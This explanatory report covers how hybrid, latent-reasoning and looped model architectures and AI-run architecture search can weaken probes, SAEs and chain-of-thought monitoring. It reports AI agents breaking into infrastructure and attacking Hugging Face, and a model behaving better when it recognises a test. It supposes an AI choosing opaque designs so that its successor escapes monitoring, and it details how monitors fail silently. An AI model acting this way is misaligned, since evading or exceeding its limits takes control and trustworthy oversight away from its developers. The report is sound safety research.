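Pure SSMs are poor at retrieving exact details from earlier text, and adding even a small proportion of attention layers largely fixes this. Recent hybrids include Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Granite 4.0 and Qwen3.5. The Qwen3.5 models have one softmax attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. The Granite 4.0 models discussed below have four attention layers and 36 Mamba-2 layers. Qwen3-Next combines Gated DeltaNet with the gated attention described in the previous section.

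Combining recurrent and attention layers can also make some problems easier than either type of layer alone. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) analyzes a task in which the item to look up depends on whether a count is odd or even. A recurrent state can track this by flipping one value, and attention can do the lookup. The paper proves that, with limited numerical precision, a hybrid needs only a constant number of written intermediate steps, while a model with only gated attention needs a number that grows with the input. A hybrid could therefore do some reasoning internally that a transformer would have to write down.

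Hybrid models would be easier to interpret if each type of layer had its own functions. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) concludes from ablations that two earlier hybrids, RecurrentGemma and Jamba, divide the work this way, with retrieval happening only in the attention layers and no contribution from the SSM layers. If this held generally, researchers could trace retrieval by applying the usual attention tools to a few layers and ignoring the rest.

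In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied how Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 retrieve information from a prompt. They gave each model a list of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, retrieval first appeared at layer 19, a softmax attention layer they call the reader. The three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it determined which pair the reader looked up.

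To show this, they ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions. When they copied those three layers' output at the last token from the first run into the second, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the output of any other group of linear-attention layers had no effect. Copying the three layers' recurrent states from just before the last token also redirected 99% of answers, but copying their input at the last token redirected none. The recurrent states therefore already encoded which key to look up before the model reached the last token.

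Further tests showed that the three layers shape the reader's query. When the researchers computed the query without these layers but kept the original keys, the reader attended most to the correct pair in only about half of the prompts. When they instead computed the keys without these layers, it did so in every prompt. An analysis of the attention layer alone would show that the reader found "mango", but not how the model had formed the query.

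Ablation alone would have been misleading. Removing the three layers cut the reader's attention to the correct pair from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly in that prompt format because later attention layers found the answer. This might explain why the 2025 study found no role for SSM layers, although it tested different models. Testing one layer at a time would also have missed the effect, since copying the output of any single layer in the group did not redirect any answers.

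The table shows how results varied across Qwen3.5 models. In the two largest, the researchers had to remove or copy several groups of layers at once because different groups guided different readers.

| Model | Accuracy after removing the query-building layers | Answers redirected by copying their output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
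| 27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Larger dense models were more robust to layer removal, so ablation was least informative in the largest one. Removing layers that could redirect 98% of the 27-billion-parameter model's answers did not reduce its accuracy. This is an example, in a working model, of the backup route described above for safety monitors. The MoE model doesn't fit the trend, and Zeng and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

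The mechanism also seems similar across types of linear attention. Zeng and colleagues replaced the query-building layers of a 1-billion-parameter Granite model with those of Qwen3.5-0.8B, using linear maps to convert between the two models' activations. Accuracy was 92% with the Qwen layers, 28% when they switched off those layers' recurrent computation, and 1% when they removed Granite's layers without replacing them. A finding about Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers may therefore apply to Granite's Mamba-2 layers despite their different equations, at least for this task.

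The earliest linear-attention layers were essential in every model, but their role is less specific to retrieval. Removing the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B disabled the model altogether, reducing retrieval to zero and raising perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to about 60,000. Replacing them with a linear map applied to each token separately restored perfect retrieval, although perplexity was still 44.7. For retrieval, these layers seem to do little more than pass on each token's identity.

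These results all come from experiments on short lists in which every key and value is a single token. Recurrent and attention layers may divide the work differently for planning, deception or the use of facts learned in training. Researchers can try the same method on those behaviours by copying outputs and recurrent states for whole groups of layers and comparing the results with ablation.

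## What an architecture change costs interpretability-based safety plans

AI companies now use some of the tools described above to decide when to interrupt a model and whether to release it. A new architecture can weaken these safeguards without anyone intending it. The damage depends on which tools a company uses and whether anyone notices that they have stopped working.

### How developers use interpretability

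Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he hoped researchers would one day examine a finished model much as doctors use a brain scan, and find problems such as a tendency to deceive. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most such problems by 2027. This long-term plan depends on interpretability tools working on whatever models companies are building by then.

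Anthropic has since reported audits of internal features in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In 2025, researchers auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 found features linked to recognizing artificial test scenarios. When they suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so behavioural tests alone had made it look somewhat safer than it was.

Activation probes have a more routine use in monitoring. A probe needs little compute because the model has already produced the activations, and scoring a token takes little more than one dot product. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probes as the first stage of their monitoring, which takes far less compute than having a language model read everything. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes similar classifiers, added with GPT-5.6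 to detect people using the model for cyberattacks.

OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to its own training runs after July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), activation classifiers check every token the model generates. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation and read the model's actions and any available reasoning. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about 20% to the computation it monitors.

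Companies also want to use such evidence in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making such arguments about reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for live monitoring that misses little and can pause a run automatically. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that following all the guidelines would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

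A safety case that relies on a monitor needs evidence that the monitor works. That evidence comes from tests on particular models, so it is less relevant to a model with a new architecture.

### Four kinds of cost

Retraining the tools is the most predictable burden of an architecture change. To refit a probe, researchers run their labelled examples through the new model and fit a new direction, which takes little computation. Training a dictionary takes much more. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters.

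But developers have to redo most of this work for every new model, even if the architecture stays the same, because a new training run generally places features along different directions. If the architecture changes, they also have to choose new sites to examine, rewrite code and perhaps design a new type of dictionary, such as the expert-specific ones for MoE layers.

A developer who changes architecture loses some of the validation gathered on earlier models. To be 95% confident that a probe misses fewer than 1% of harmful cases, a developer has to test it on about 300 such cases without a miss. Real incidents are rare, so most of these cases have to be artificial. Prompts that made an old model misbehave may not work on the new one. When two models share an architecture, a developer can argue that the old results partly apply to the new model. This argument is weaker if the new model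 stores or moves information differently, though it is unclear whether anyone has measured by how much.

Some tools fail visibly when the architecture changes. An SAE built for vectors with 2,816 entries can't accept vectors with 4,096, and a program that plots attention patterns has nothing to plot for a state-space layer. These failures cause delays, but nobody mistakes them for evidence of safety. A developer can hold the model back until the tool works again. OpenAI applied a similar rule in August 2026, when it kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security standards.

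Other tools keep producing plausible but wrong output. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector that stops working raises no error. Earlier sections gave similar examples. Attribution patching can show no effect when a slightly larger change would switch experts, attention weights can rank tokens wrongly once a gate rescales the output, and the extra LayerNorm in SoLU models preserved features that raters didn't see.

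Training a new SAE doesn't rule out this problem, since SAEs can score well on the usual tests without finding a network's true features. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that inspects the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contribute to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. The team would be wrong if features with harmless descriptions were responsible for deception. In a hybrid model, the computation behind the deception could also be in a recurrent state that the team's SAEs never covered.

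### A probe with an old threshold

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer monitors 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 involve harmful behaviour. A probe scores each transcript and raises an alert if the score is above 2.33. Scores average 0 for harmless transcripts and 3.61 for harmful ones, and in both groups they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The probe catches 90 of the harmful transcripts and raises 999 false alarms.

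The developer then moves to a new architecture, fits a new probe direction of length 1, and keeps the old threshold. Suppose activations in the new model are 40% smaller, so all the scores shrink by 40%. Such changes are realistic, since the attention gates described earlier reduced a model's largest activations by about 90%. Alternatively, suppose the scores keep their old spread but the new model represents the harmful behaviour less distinctly, so harmful transcripts average only 1.5. The table shows the results in each case.

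| Situation | Threshold | Harmful cases caught | Harmful cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.33 | 90 | 10 | 999 | 98.99% |
| New model, smaller scores | 2.33 | 39 | 61 | 5 | 99.93% |
| New model, smaller scores, new threshold | 1.40 | 90 | 10 | 999 | 98.99% |
| New model, weaker separation | 2.33 | 20 | 80 | 999 | 98.92% |
| New model, weaker separation, new threshold | 0.22 | 90 | 10 | about 41,300 | 58.7% |

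When the scores shrink, the probe misses six times as many harmful transcripts, but its accuracy rises. Accuracy counts every transcript equally, and 99.9% of them are harmless, so avoiding 994 false alarms outweighs missing 51 more harmful transcripts. A monitor that never raised an alert would be 99.90% accurate, which is higher than the original probe's accuracy. The staff who read the alerts might also be pleased, because false alarms have almost disappeared.

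Shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged, so the AUC stays the same and a lower threshold restores the original performance. A developer who checked only the AUC would miss that the old threshold no longer works as well. If the scores separate harmful from harmless transcripts less clearly, the AUC falls and no threshold restores the original performance. Catching 90 harmful transcripts would then mean investigating more than 41,000 harmless ones.

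In a system like OpenAI's, a miss at the first stage matters more than it would in a single check, because the later investigators examine only the cases that reach them. Improving those investigators would not help catch the 61 missed transcripts.

A developer can detect large losses with a small test that plants known harmful cases and reports misses and false alarms separately. Out of 20 planted cases, the probe should catch about 18 in the old model and about eight in the new model with smaller scores. The test works only if the planted cases resemble real ones, and showing that misses are very rare still requires the 300 cases.

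### Why transformers have to write down long reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read these steps or have another model monitor them. This takes less work than interpreting activations, and it depends more directly on the architecture.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives the standard account of why a transformer must pass some intermediate results of a long calculation through its written text. In a transformer, information never moves from a late layer back to an early one, except when the model writes a token and then reads it as input. A transformer with 32 layers can therefore apply at most 32 layers in sequence before it has to write something down.

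Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks. They add that people can understand the chain of thought by default, because models learn from ordinary language. If severe harms such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of a company's control require long planning, a monitor has a good chance of seeing some of the plan.

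They distinguish between a model that needs to think out loud and one that only tends to. A model may write down reasoning that it could have done silently. This helps a monitor, but different training could make it disappear. Even when a model needs to write down its reasoning, the text may look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning, and a model could use words with private meanings.

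The argument about working memory depends on the architecture. The recurrent states described in the previous section already weaken it a little, since they let a hybrid model complete some tasks with fewer written steps. Latent reasoning weakens the argument much more, because the model carries intermediate steps in hidden vectors instead of written tokens.

### Coconut and looped transformers

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. During a latent step, the model skips the vocabulary and takes its own final vector, h_t, as the next input:

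ordinary step: next input = embedding(token chosen from h_t)

latent step: next input = h_t

Training starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with latent ones. The final model takes several latent steps and then writes its answer. In a model with 32 layers, six latent steps let information pass through another 192 layers without the model writing a word.

A latent step can also carry more information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most 16 bits, whereas a vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 12,000 bits. The model can't use all of that capacity reliably, but it doesn't have to reduce the step to a single token.

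A looped transformer, also called a depth-recurrent transformer, runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. One example is Huginn-3.5B, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its first layers convert the input into a vector e, a central block repeatedly updates a hidden state s, and its last layers convert the final state into token scores:

s_(i+1) = R(s_i, e)

Huginn has two initial layers, four looped layers and two final layers. If the looped layers run 32 times, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, but the model stores the weights of only eight.

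Efficiency is the main attraction of both designs. Every written step requires the model to generate at least one token, and most words in a chain of thought contribute more to grammar than to calculation. Looping lets a developer use more computation on a hard problem without storing more parameters. Some researchers also hope hidden vectors can express reasoning that is hard to put into words.

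These designs can do more work between written tokens, so their written reasoning can leave out more of the steps, even when a looped model writes a long chain of thought. A monitor may no longer see the steps where the model evaluated and rejected a plan, or identified its task as a test, even if the final answer looks the same.

Latent-reasoning and looped models also complicate activation monitoring. OpenAI's classifiers run at every token the model generates, but a Coconut model generates no token during a latent step, and a looped model may update its state 32 times for a single token. Developers would have to extend the monitor to these hidden steps and decide which to check. A probe fitted to the fourth pass through a loop might not work on the twentieth.

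### Attempts to decode the hidden steps

If researchers could translate hidden steps into words, latent reasoning would be much less of a problem for these safety plans. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Huginn with arithmetic problems in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*. They used the logit lens, as in the Mamba tests, and a "coda lens", which passes the hidden state through the model's last layers before decoding it. If the model worked step by step, an intermediate result should rank highly among the decoded tokens before the final answer does.

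The study found only limited evidence of this pattern, and its results depended heavily on the layer of the loop and the lens used for decoding. A monitor based on one layer and one lens could therefore show fluent tokens that another reasonable choice of layer or lens would contradict, and the output would not indicate which to trust.

Studies also suggest that Coconut may not use its latent steps at all. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that the latent vectors lie far from the embeddings of ordinary words, and that altering them has little effect on the model's behaviour. It concludes that the vectors serve mainly as placeholders, while the model relies on shortcuts it learned during training.

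Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion on ProsQA, a set of puzzles in which the model must find a path through a network of logical statements. The original Coconut study had suggested that latent steps search several paths at once, because when the model took some latent steps and then continued in words, the probabilities of those words resembled a search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that this doesn't show that the model needs the search, because Coconut can solve ProsQA when forced to answer without any reasoning steps.

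Other models may really search paths in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a concurrent study that reported parallel search in models trained from scratch to use latent reasoning, but not in models fine-tuned to use it. In one theoretical version of this search, the vector at step i is the average of the embeddings of all points reachable in i steps.

Such an average would be hard to translate into a word. If the embeddings are perpendicular and of equal length, the average of two has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, and the average of 16 has only 0.25. A decoder that printed the closest word would show one candidate and omit the other 15. This is also superposition, but the overlapping items are alternative lines of reasoning.

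Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied how the vectors change from step to step. In CODI, another latent reasoning method, the vectors settled into a stable pattern. In Coconut, small differences grew. This result and the finding that altering Coconut's latent steps hardly matters can both be true if the model's answer doesn't depend on the path those steps take. A monitor that followed the path closely would then be tracking something with little influence on the answer.

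*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The researchers used probes to find meaningful directions in the latent vectors, then edited the vectors along those directions while the model ran. The edits improved the model's reasoning without changing its weights, so the edited vectors did affect the result. But an edit can improve an answer even if the probe's label doesn't fully describe what the model was doing.

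The two sets of findings suggest that the readability of a latent reasoning model depends on both its architecture and how it learned to reason. That is encouraging for design, but it makes a decoder's success on one model weak evidence that a decoder will work on another. None of these experiments tested whether a decoder could expose a model that was trying to hide something.

### The advice on architecture

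Korbak and colleagues list several threats to monitoring, including latent reasoning and training that rewards models for writing reasoning that looks good. They recommend that developers evaluate how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They also want researchers to measure how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, and to study hybrid designs that keep part of the reasoning visible.

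For new architectures, they suggest that developers consider whether to proceed with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and record the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. This advice is modest because it sets no minimum level of monitorability and would not require a public record for a model used only internally. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 happened during training and evaluation, so internal use can matter as much as release.

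Korbak and colleagues also warn against preserving the current form of written reasoning in every case. Some training methods that directly shape the reasoning might make models safer even if they made monitoring slightly less effective. An architecture could pose a similar trade-off if, for example, it made written reasoning harder to monitor but activations much easier to interpret.

Safety cases make this advice a requirement. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that the approach works only if the most advanced systems continue to resemble language models with monitorable reasoning. Developers might use training to keep the reasoning monitorable, or train another model to translate hidden reasoning into text. They would also have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe using only the reasoning it can do in a single pass.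 This would be harder to show for a looped model, which can do more reasoning in each pass.

The translator could also fail silently. Barez and colleagues warn that a substitute model can match another model's output while using a different internal method. A translator might likewise produce a convincing account that predicts the right answer but omits the real reasons for it.

Companies have started to track the problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Its model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

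News reports have separately said that Astra uses looped transformers, but they don't establish that looping caused the decrease in monitorability. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said they were alarmed mainly by the precedent, not necessarily because looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

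*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a statement that OpenAI is also looking into replacements for chain-of-thought monitoring, including methods based on activations. Such methods could recover some of what written reasoning used to reveal. But a new architecture that reduces written reasoning may also require new probes, so the developer would have to rely on the replacement when it had the shortest track record.

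### How much of the cost developers can avoid

One reply is that behavioural tests still work, because a developer can give the same prompts to a transformer, a state-space model or a looped model and compare what they do. Some evidence also suggests that losing interpretability tools would do little harm at present. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave no clear benefit to automated auditors.

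Behavioural tests have known gaps, though. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Standard tests missed the behaviour, but MacDiarmid and colleagues detected it from activations in 2024. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes often detected deception better than methods that used only a model's text.

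Written reasoning also gives monitors information beyond a model's actions. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors given only a model's actions and final answers performed moderately well, those given only its chain of thought did significantly better, and those given everything did best. A company that had to rely on actions alone would therefore have a weaker monitor, even if it kept all its behavioural tests.

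Tools have often transferred to new architectures, as probes and steering vectors did to Mamba. This makes the effort of retraining them less worrying, especially for probes, which companies report using most routinely and which take the least effort to refit. But those experiments measured the average performance of tools fitted to the new model, so they don't show that an old threshold remains valid or that a refitted probe catches rare harmful cases.

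Some efficient designs may even be easier to interpret. The earlier evidence on gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts neurons suggests this, although neither case is settled. Looped transformers might also be easier, since a model like Huginn has only eight layers of weights for an effective depth of 132. A researcher who understood one looped layer could apply that knowledge to every pass. However, the layer receives a different state each time, and the inconsistent results from the two lenses suggest that one interpretation may not fit every pass.

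The benefits of hidden reasoning can also be small. Lu and colleagues found that running Huginn's loop more times improved its arithmetic only slightly, and it still did far worse than models that wrote out their steps. If that held for larger models, developers would lose little by keeping the reasoning in words. It may not hold, since Huginn is small and companies have strong reasons to improve hidden reasoning.

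Developers could estimate how much a new architecture would weaken a safety plan before committing to an expensive training run. They could train two small models that differ only in architecture, refit the same probes to both, and test them on the same planted harmful cases. They could then compare how many cases each probe misses at a fixed rate of false alarms, and how much of a difficult task each model can complete without writing out intermediate steps. This comparison would be just as useful if an AI system had proposed the new design.

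## Whether architecture search is a low-risk task for AI systems

AI systems can search for new architectures by writing the code for a new layer, training small models that use it, and choosing what to try next from the results. The argument for delegating this task is that engineers can test each design and people still approve the expensive training runs. The main objection is that the tests measure accuracy and efficiency, so a search could make models harder to interpret without anyone noticing.

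### Faster code and new architectures

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, improves programs by repeated selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model alters some of the better programs found so far and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication routine in Gemini by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%, and sped up FlashAttention, a widely used attention routine, by up to 32.5%.

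Changes like these should have little effect on interpretability, since a faster routine performs the same calculation. Apart from rounding differences, the model's activations stay the same, so probes and SAEs still work. Engineers can also compare the old and new outputs directly. VentureBeat reports that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit change, which Google's chip designers validated before including it in an upcoming chip.

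Architecture search is different because each candidate is supposed to compute something new. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, a system that searches for better forms of linear attention. It starts from DeltaNet, which is Gated DeltaNet without the factor that fades the whole state. One cycle works as follows:

1. **Propose.** The system keeps a pool of its 50 highest-scoring designs. A language model receives one design from the top ten to modify and four others for reference, along with relevant notes on published papers. It then writes a rationale and the code for a new layer.
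2. **Check.** Other model calls reject designs that are too similar to earlier ones or contain errors, such as letting a token use information from later tokens.
3. **Train small.** The system trains a 20-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens. It stops the run if training is more than twice as slow as the baseline or the loss is suspiciously low.
4. **Score.** The score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: the improvement in loss, the improvement on benchmarks, and a rating from a language model acting as judge.
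5. **Select.** High-scoring designs enter the pool, and a written analysis of each result informs later proposals.

The best designs then go through larger tests.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Designs trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 beat the best existing designs |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | 4 beat Mamba-2 on average |

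The best final model averaged 52.01 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba-2. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Xu and colleagues measured these results themselves, but they released the code and all 105 designs, so other researchers can check the results.

Later systems use stronger models and cover more of the training process. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies a similar loop to architecture, training data and training algorithms. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Liu, An and colleagues gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds and a budget of 80 research attempts. The search started from Gated DeltaNet-2 and used models with 150 million parameters. The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, also beat Gated DeltaNet-2 at 1.3 billion parameters in every category tested.

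### What AI companies report

It is less clear how much architecture work AI systems do inside the largest AI companies. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records. The 26% covers all kinds of AI research, so it doesn't show what share of architecture work Claude leads.

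Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a narrower test, similar to AlphaEvolve's work, in which Claude must speed up code that trains a small model while passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. In another experiment, Claude agents researched how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the best possible result, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An architecture chosen in small tests might not transfer cleanly either.

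OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organization uses 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI says people choose which results to pursue and whether to scale systems up.

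These company figures are self-reported, and outsiders have only partly checked them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of AI's contribution came from models assisting human researchers. METR's estimate doesn't isolate architecture work either.

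### The case for low risk

An architecture is code, so engineers can record every change and undo it. ASI-Arch stores all its completed experiments. In Liu and colleagues' system, each agent must state in advance what result would count against its idea. Candidate designs also run first in models too small to do much harm. A person normally sees the results and approves a design before it reaches an expensive run.

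The designs found so far also contain mostly familiar parts. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of each component in their 105 best designs. The model attributed 48.6% to published research, 44.8% to earlier experiments in the search, and only 6.6% to original ideas. The designs relied heavily on gates and convolutions, which researchers already include when they trace information through Mamba.

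Companies can also monitor the agents. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action by the agents on its most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions in August 2026.

Each safeguard has limits. Undoing a code change is easy before a large training run, but afterwards, returning to the old architecture means training another large model, and the company may have built its software and products around the new architecture. Human approval takes time that companies may not have. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

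Research records may be unreliable if the computers that store them have been compromised. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service used for training. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents altered any research records, but the incident weakens an argument that depends on those records being reliable.

### What the score leaves out

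ASI-Arch's score has no interpretability term. The judge's score covers complexity, computational efficiency, elegance and novelty. A candidate that scores 0.7 for loss, 0.6 for benchmarks and 0.5 from the judge gets an overall score of 0.6, whether researchers could interpret most of its neurons or none of them. Liu and colleagues don't score interpretability either. They average improvements in loss, common-sense reasoning and retrieval, and reject designs that take at least 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline.

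Architecture search could pass over a more interpretable design such as SoLU. SoLU models performed almost the same as ordinary ones, but raters could interpret more of their neurons, at least when the neurons were strongly active. A search that scored only loss would rate the two designs about equally. If it also rewarded speed, it would choose the ordinary design, because SoLU slowed training slightly.

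An architecture search that ignores interpretability doesn't necessarily make it worse. Gated MLPs, for example, spread because they improved performance, and they may have made neurons easier to interpret. The effect of a search depends on whether high-scoring designs tend to be hard to interpret, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured this.

In ASI-Arch, a neglected property did get worse. Its score has no separate term for memory, although the judge was supposed to consider efficiency. The five final designs used 42 to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and processed 18 to 32% fewer tokens per second during training. Their accuracy also improved more on the benchmarks used during the search, by an average of 0.77 points, than on six others, where the average gain was 0.29.

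Other searches had similar problems. When Liu and colleagues scored candidates only on language modelling, the improvements carried over less consistently to other tests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Those experts could recognize an invalid answer, but a developer who never tests interpretability would have no similar way to notice a problem.

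The new designs could be easier or harder to interpret than the old ones. One ASI-Arch finalist separates direct copying from other processing, which might help a researcher find where the model copies text. But it divides the other processing among several branches, with gates that change from token to token. Context-First DeltaNet adds a recurrent vector whose contribution doesn't depend on the query, so a researcher who traced only the original matrix memory would miss that contribution.

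### Accidental loss and deliberate choice

An architecture search can make models harder to interpret by accident if the score it optimizes leaves interpretability out. The evidence for this, from SoLU's neurons and ASI-Arch's memory use, is indirect. Nobody seems to have shown that an AI-run search made a model harder to interpret.

A misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might instead choose an opaque design to make its successor harder to monitor. In ASI-Arch's small tests, 1,350 designs beat the baseline, so a system choosing among them could favour the opaque ones and still report real improvements. But it would need to predict which designs would defeat the company's tools in a much larger model, which human researchers can't yet do reliably.

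There seems to be no documented case of an AI system choosing an architecture to escape oversight. The July incident shows that agents can break through security boundaries, which makes the possibility harder to dismiss, but it isn't evidence that they prefer opaque designs.

Such a choice would also be hard to detect. A monitor that checks for dangerous actions would find only an ordinary code edit with good benchmark results. Automated reviewers might not help, because they could have the same hidden preference. In the system built by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra both proposes and reviews designs.

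Developers could look for a pattern across many decisions. If a system chose at random between two designs with equal scores, the chance of it picking the less interpretable one ten times out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. Such a pattern wouldn't prove a hidden motive, since opaque designs might have a legitimate advantage that the score missed. Testing the designs themselves is more practical, because it can reveal a loss of interpretability whatever the cause.

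### Testing interpretability during the search

A developer could test every candidate architecture for interpretability. The tests might check how well probes find known properties, whether researchers can recover a circuit they already understand, and how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down.

Testing designs for interpretability takes more compute if it happens earlier in the search. ASI-Arch's small-scale stage used about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per design. If a test suite took one GPU-hour per design, testing every design would add about 18% to that stage. Testing only the 150 that advanced would add 1.5%, but the search might already have discarded the most interpretable designs. Human ratings would take much longer. At the pace of the SoLU study, rating 60 neurons takes one or two hours, so a single rater would need 1,800 to 3,500 hours to rate that many in every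 design, or 5 to 10 hours for the five finalists.

The developer would also have to decide how the result affects selection. If interpretability were a fourth, equally weighted term in ASI-Arch's score, a gain of 0.2 in the loss term would cancel a drop of 0.2 in interpretability. A minimum standard for interpretability would prevent this trade, just as Liu and colleagues' speed requirement rules out slow designs, however accurate.

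Any test used for selection can be gamed, even without deliberate deception. Among thousands of candidates, some will score well by luck or because their computation has moved to a place the test doesn't examine, as may have happened with the extra LayerNorm in SoLU models. SAE scores would be especially risky to optimize, since partly random SAEs can do almost as well as ordinary ones. Developers could reserve some tests for the finalists, as Xu and colleagues did with six benchmarks. They would also have to repeat the tests on larger models, because SoLU's advantage was much less certain in the largest model.

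Another check is the matched comparison described in the previous section, with the old architecture as the baseline. Small-scale searches already train a baseline, so the comparison mostly adds interpretability work. At full scale, training a second model could nearly double the training cost, so developers would probably make the comparison at an intermediate size.

A developer could game this comparison by choosing an unusually opaque baseline or by spending more effort tuning the tools for the new model. Fixing the baseline and the tuning budget in advance would help. The baseline shouldn't change each time the developer adopts a new design. If each of ten successive designs scored 5% lower than the one before, every step might look acceptable, but the last would score only about 60% as high as the original.

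No developer, law or standard seems to require an interpretability test for each candidate or a matched model. OpenAI evaluates how well it can monitor models' written reasoning, but that doesn't test whether researchers can interpret the models' activations.

### Approval and disclosure

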